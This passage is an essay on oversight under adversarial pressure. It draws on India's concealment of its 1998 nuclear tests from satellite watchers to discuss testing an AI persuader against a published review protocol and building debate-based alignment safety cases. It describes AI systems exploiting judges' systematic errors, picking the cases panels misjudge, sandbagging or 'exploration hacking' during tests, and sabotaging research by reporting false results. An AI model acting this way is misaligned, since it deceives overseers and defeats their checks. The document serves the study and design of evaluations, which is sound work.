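India's nuclear tests of May 1998 show what can happen when a party knows how it is being watched. In December 1995, American analysts saw in satellite images that India was preparing a test at Pokhran, a desert site in Rajasthan. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), the US ambassador demanded that India stop and showed its government some of the images as proof. India suspended the preparations, but it now knew which signs the analysts looked for.

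In 1998 India hid its preparations for nuclear tests. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They hid cables under sand and vegetation, and visiting scientists wore military fatigues to look like maintenance staff. India carried out the tests on 11 May, and the US government had no warning.

The signs are like a rubric, while the times of the satellite passes are like the outcome of a draw. An analyst's estimate on the Federation of American Scientists website (FAS, 1998) gives the times when five American satellites could see the site. It shows gaps of three to seven hours, generally two a day, and places the tests near the middle of one. This is weak evidence that India timed the tests to fit the gap, because two such gaps cover 6 to 14 hours a day, and a test at a random time would have fallen inside one 25% to 58% of the time.

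Other failures contributed. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the case for the director of the CIA, said in a press briefing (reproduced in FAS, 1998) that India had taken pains to avoid signs it may have learned were useful to the United States. But when a reporter asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he answered "About equal." Analysts had assumed that India's new government would not act on its election promises, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to the subject. Best (1998) adds in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that the agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly. Nobody can tell from one case how much India's knowledge contributed by itself.

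The accounts also disagree about whether India staged a diversion. Clark writes that India made a minor missile test on the other side of the country look like a major one to draw the satellites away. Jeremiah, speaking less than a month after the event, gave that story little credence.

Jeremiah believed that showing the images in 1995 had probably prevented a test at that time, but he said that the agencies then needed to look for other signs. A panel faces the same trade-off whenever it explains a rejection. If the waterworks tells an applicant that the simulations lacked floods, an honest applicant can run the missing tests, but a dishonest one learns what to fake. The panel could give the reason and ask for a different kind of evidence next time, such as readings from a trial on one section of pipe. Clark similarly thinks that after 1995 analysts should have seen the risk of relying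 heavily on images.

### A fair test of a protocol

The waterworks would have to test its protocol against a persuader that knows the rules. It could collect old proposals whose results it knows and have a water chemist plant flaws in some of the sound ones. The AI system, given the rules, would then argue for accepting every proposal before judges who don't know which ones are flawed.

One group of judges would face a naive version of the system, which knows the goal but not the protocol. Another would face the system after it had read the full protocol and made several practice attempts. Both versions have to use the same model, or the test can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of ability. To learn which kind of knowledge matters, the waterworks could add the protocol's text, the judges' reactions and the outcome of the draw one at a time, in separate groups. A group with no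 protocol would show whether the protocol helps at all.

Suppose half the proposals are sound, a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection, and the test gives the following invented results.

| Procedure | Unsound proposals accepted | Sound proposals rejected | Loss per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protocol, informed persuader | 45% | 3% | 114 |
| Protocol, naive persuader | 10% | 10% | 30 |
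| Protocol, informed persuader | 25% | 4% | 64.5 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 50 |

In this example, both sides of the dispute would be partly right. As its defenders expect, the protocol removes almost half the loss that an informed persuader would cause without it. But a persuader that knows the rules still causes more than twice the loss that a naive one does. A waterworks that tested only against the naive persuader would conclude that its protocol was better than rejecting everything, which is false for the informed persuader it actually faces.

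The example also shows why the test needs sound proposals. The informed system gets more of them accepted because it knows what evidence the panel wants, and that is a benefit of publishing the rules. If the system argued only for unsound proposals, a panel that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

*Jagged Judges* reports that, on questions with known answers, 70% of the verdict changes caused by the adaptive persuader were away from the right answer. The judges may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, but this figure doesn't show that, because the persuader always argued against the judge's first verdict. If a judge was right 70% of the time to begin with and then changed its mind at random, 70% of its changes would also be for the worse. A fairer comparison would give the share of initially wrong verdicts that persuasion corrected and the share of initially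 right verdicts that it spoiled.

The waterworks should let the system practise on one set of proposals and judges and then test it on new ones, so that the test measures what the system has learned about the protocol and not what it remembers about particular cases. The waterworks should also report how much practice it allowed.

In its alignment research agenda, UK AISI proposes a stricter separation for testing alignment methods. A red team, whose job is to make the method fail, trains a model to have bad goals, using any data and techniques it likes within a limit on computing power. Other researchers then apply the method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. The waterworks could do the same by letting the red team read the protocol but keeping its strategy from the judges. If the judges knew which trick was coming, they would look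 for it, and the test would show only that people can catch a trick they expect.

The choice of cases could still make the protocol look too good. UK AISI warns that tasks that people can easily supervise may be unusually favourable to oversight methods and hide their failures. Old proposals with known results have this problem, since someone has already worked out whether they were sound. The planted flaws are also ones that a human chemist could think of, so a more capable system might use different kinds of flaws.

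### What a clean result can show

Suppose an informed persuader makes 300 attempts to get an unsound proposal accepted, and the panel rejects every one. If the true rate of false acceptance were 1%, the chance of 300 rejections in a row would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The waterworks can say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at this confidence level. The limit is roughly 10% after 30 failed attempts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

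The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is hard to arrange with people. Suppose ten panels judge 30 proposals each, and verdicts from the same panel have a correlation of 0.1. Each panel's 30 verdicts then count as about 8 independent ones, by the same kind of formula that was used to count nine AI judges as about two. The 300 trials count as about 77, and the limit rises to almost 4%.

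Comparing two persuaders often takes hundreds of trials. The waterworks would need about 100 unsound proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 10% to 25%, and nearly 700 in each for a rise from 10% to 15%. Knowledge of the rules may therefore matter a good deal even if a small test finds no significant difference between naive and informed persuaders.

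The figure also applies only to the persuader tested, however many trials are run. A newer model, or the same model with more practice, could succeed far more often. *Jagged Judges* found that the same persuader's success could also vary widely with the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of the verdicts when the judge was a copy of itself, but 47% when the judge came from another company. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Reasoning, the figures were 19% and 36%.

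The rate is also an average, and Voudouris and colleagues' warning about juries applies here too, since a persuader can pick the cases that judges get wrong. UK AISI considers the worst case for safety to be a capable system that controls where the errors occur. If the panel would wrongly accept one unsound proposal in a hundred, and the system can recognise that one, it can submit only that one.

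The system might also hold back its best argument during the test if it wants a particular verdict later and suspects that the waterworks is only testing it now. A clean result would then show how well the system hid its abilities.

### What a safety case for debate would need

Developers could combine such tests with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company that uses a system to do research and fears that the system might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate.

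Buhl and colleagues' argument holds only if the system has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible, and if playing well means being right in all but a small share of cases. That share also has to stay small once the company deploys the system, which the researchers try to ensure by continuing the training, and the setting has to be one where a few errors can't do serious harm.

The problem with the first of these is that the system may hold back. A model might avoid a strategy during training because success would reinforce it, or withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to have a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what the suspect model should be able to find. Another is to keep training one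 debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's rewards don't fall much, it probably wasn't leaving good strategies unused.

The second depends on the judges. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but the system learns to exploit systematic ones. The company could look for systematic mistakes in trial debates on mathematics, where it can check the answers, though judges who do well there may do badly on questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody has decided how much systematic error is acceptable.

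In their sketch, an AI model imitates the human judges, so the company must also show that the imitation is accurate. All nine AI judges in *Jagged Judges* changed verdicts under pressure, which is a reason for caution. But those judges had no opposing debater to answer the persuader, and the researchers had not trained them to imitate people.

Some of the remedies would change the protocol instead of the judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. UK AISI describes a protocol whose designers assume that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol tests whether an opponent who chose those questions could reverse the final answer, and if so, it reports that it is uncertain. Roughly as Kerckhoffs did with the cipher, the designers assume that the other side already knows the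 judges' weaknesses.

The waterworks differs most from the imagined AI company on the last requirement. The company's system works in a sealed data centre, which the staff reset after every job. If it takes 1,000 actions in a job and gets 0.5% of them wrong, it makes about five errors. If effective sabotage would take 50 errors, the company can tolerate five, even if each does as much harm as possible. The waterworks can't rely on the same argument, because a single unsafe schedule could make a whole town ill. A trial on an isolated section of the network would bring it closer to the company's position, because an unsafe schedule accepted by mistake would then have to get past another check before it hurt many people.

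Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers too often write a safety case after development, to justify deploying a finished system. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. A debate protocol would need the same continuing use of a safety case, because its safety depends on things that change. The developer would have to repeat the tests when a more capable persuader arrives, when new judges replace the old ones, and when enough verdicts have become public for a persuader to learn how the judges react.
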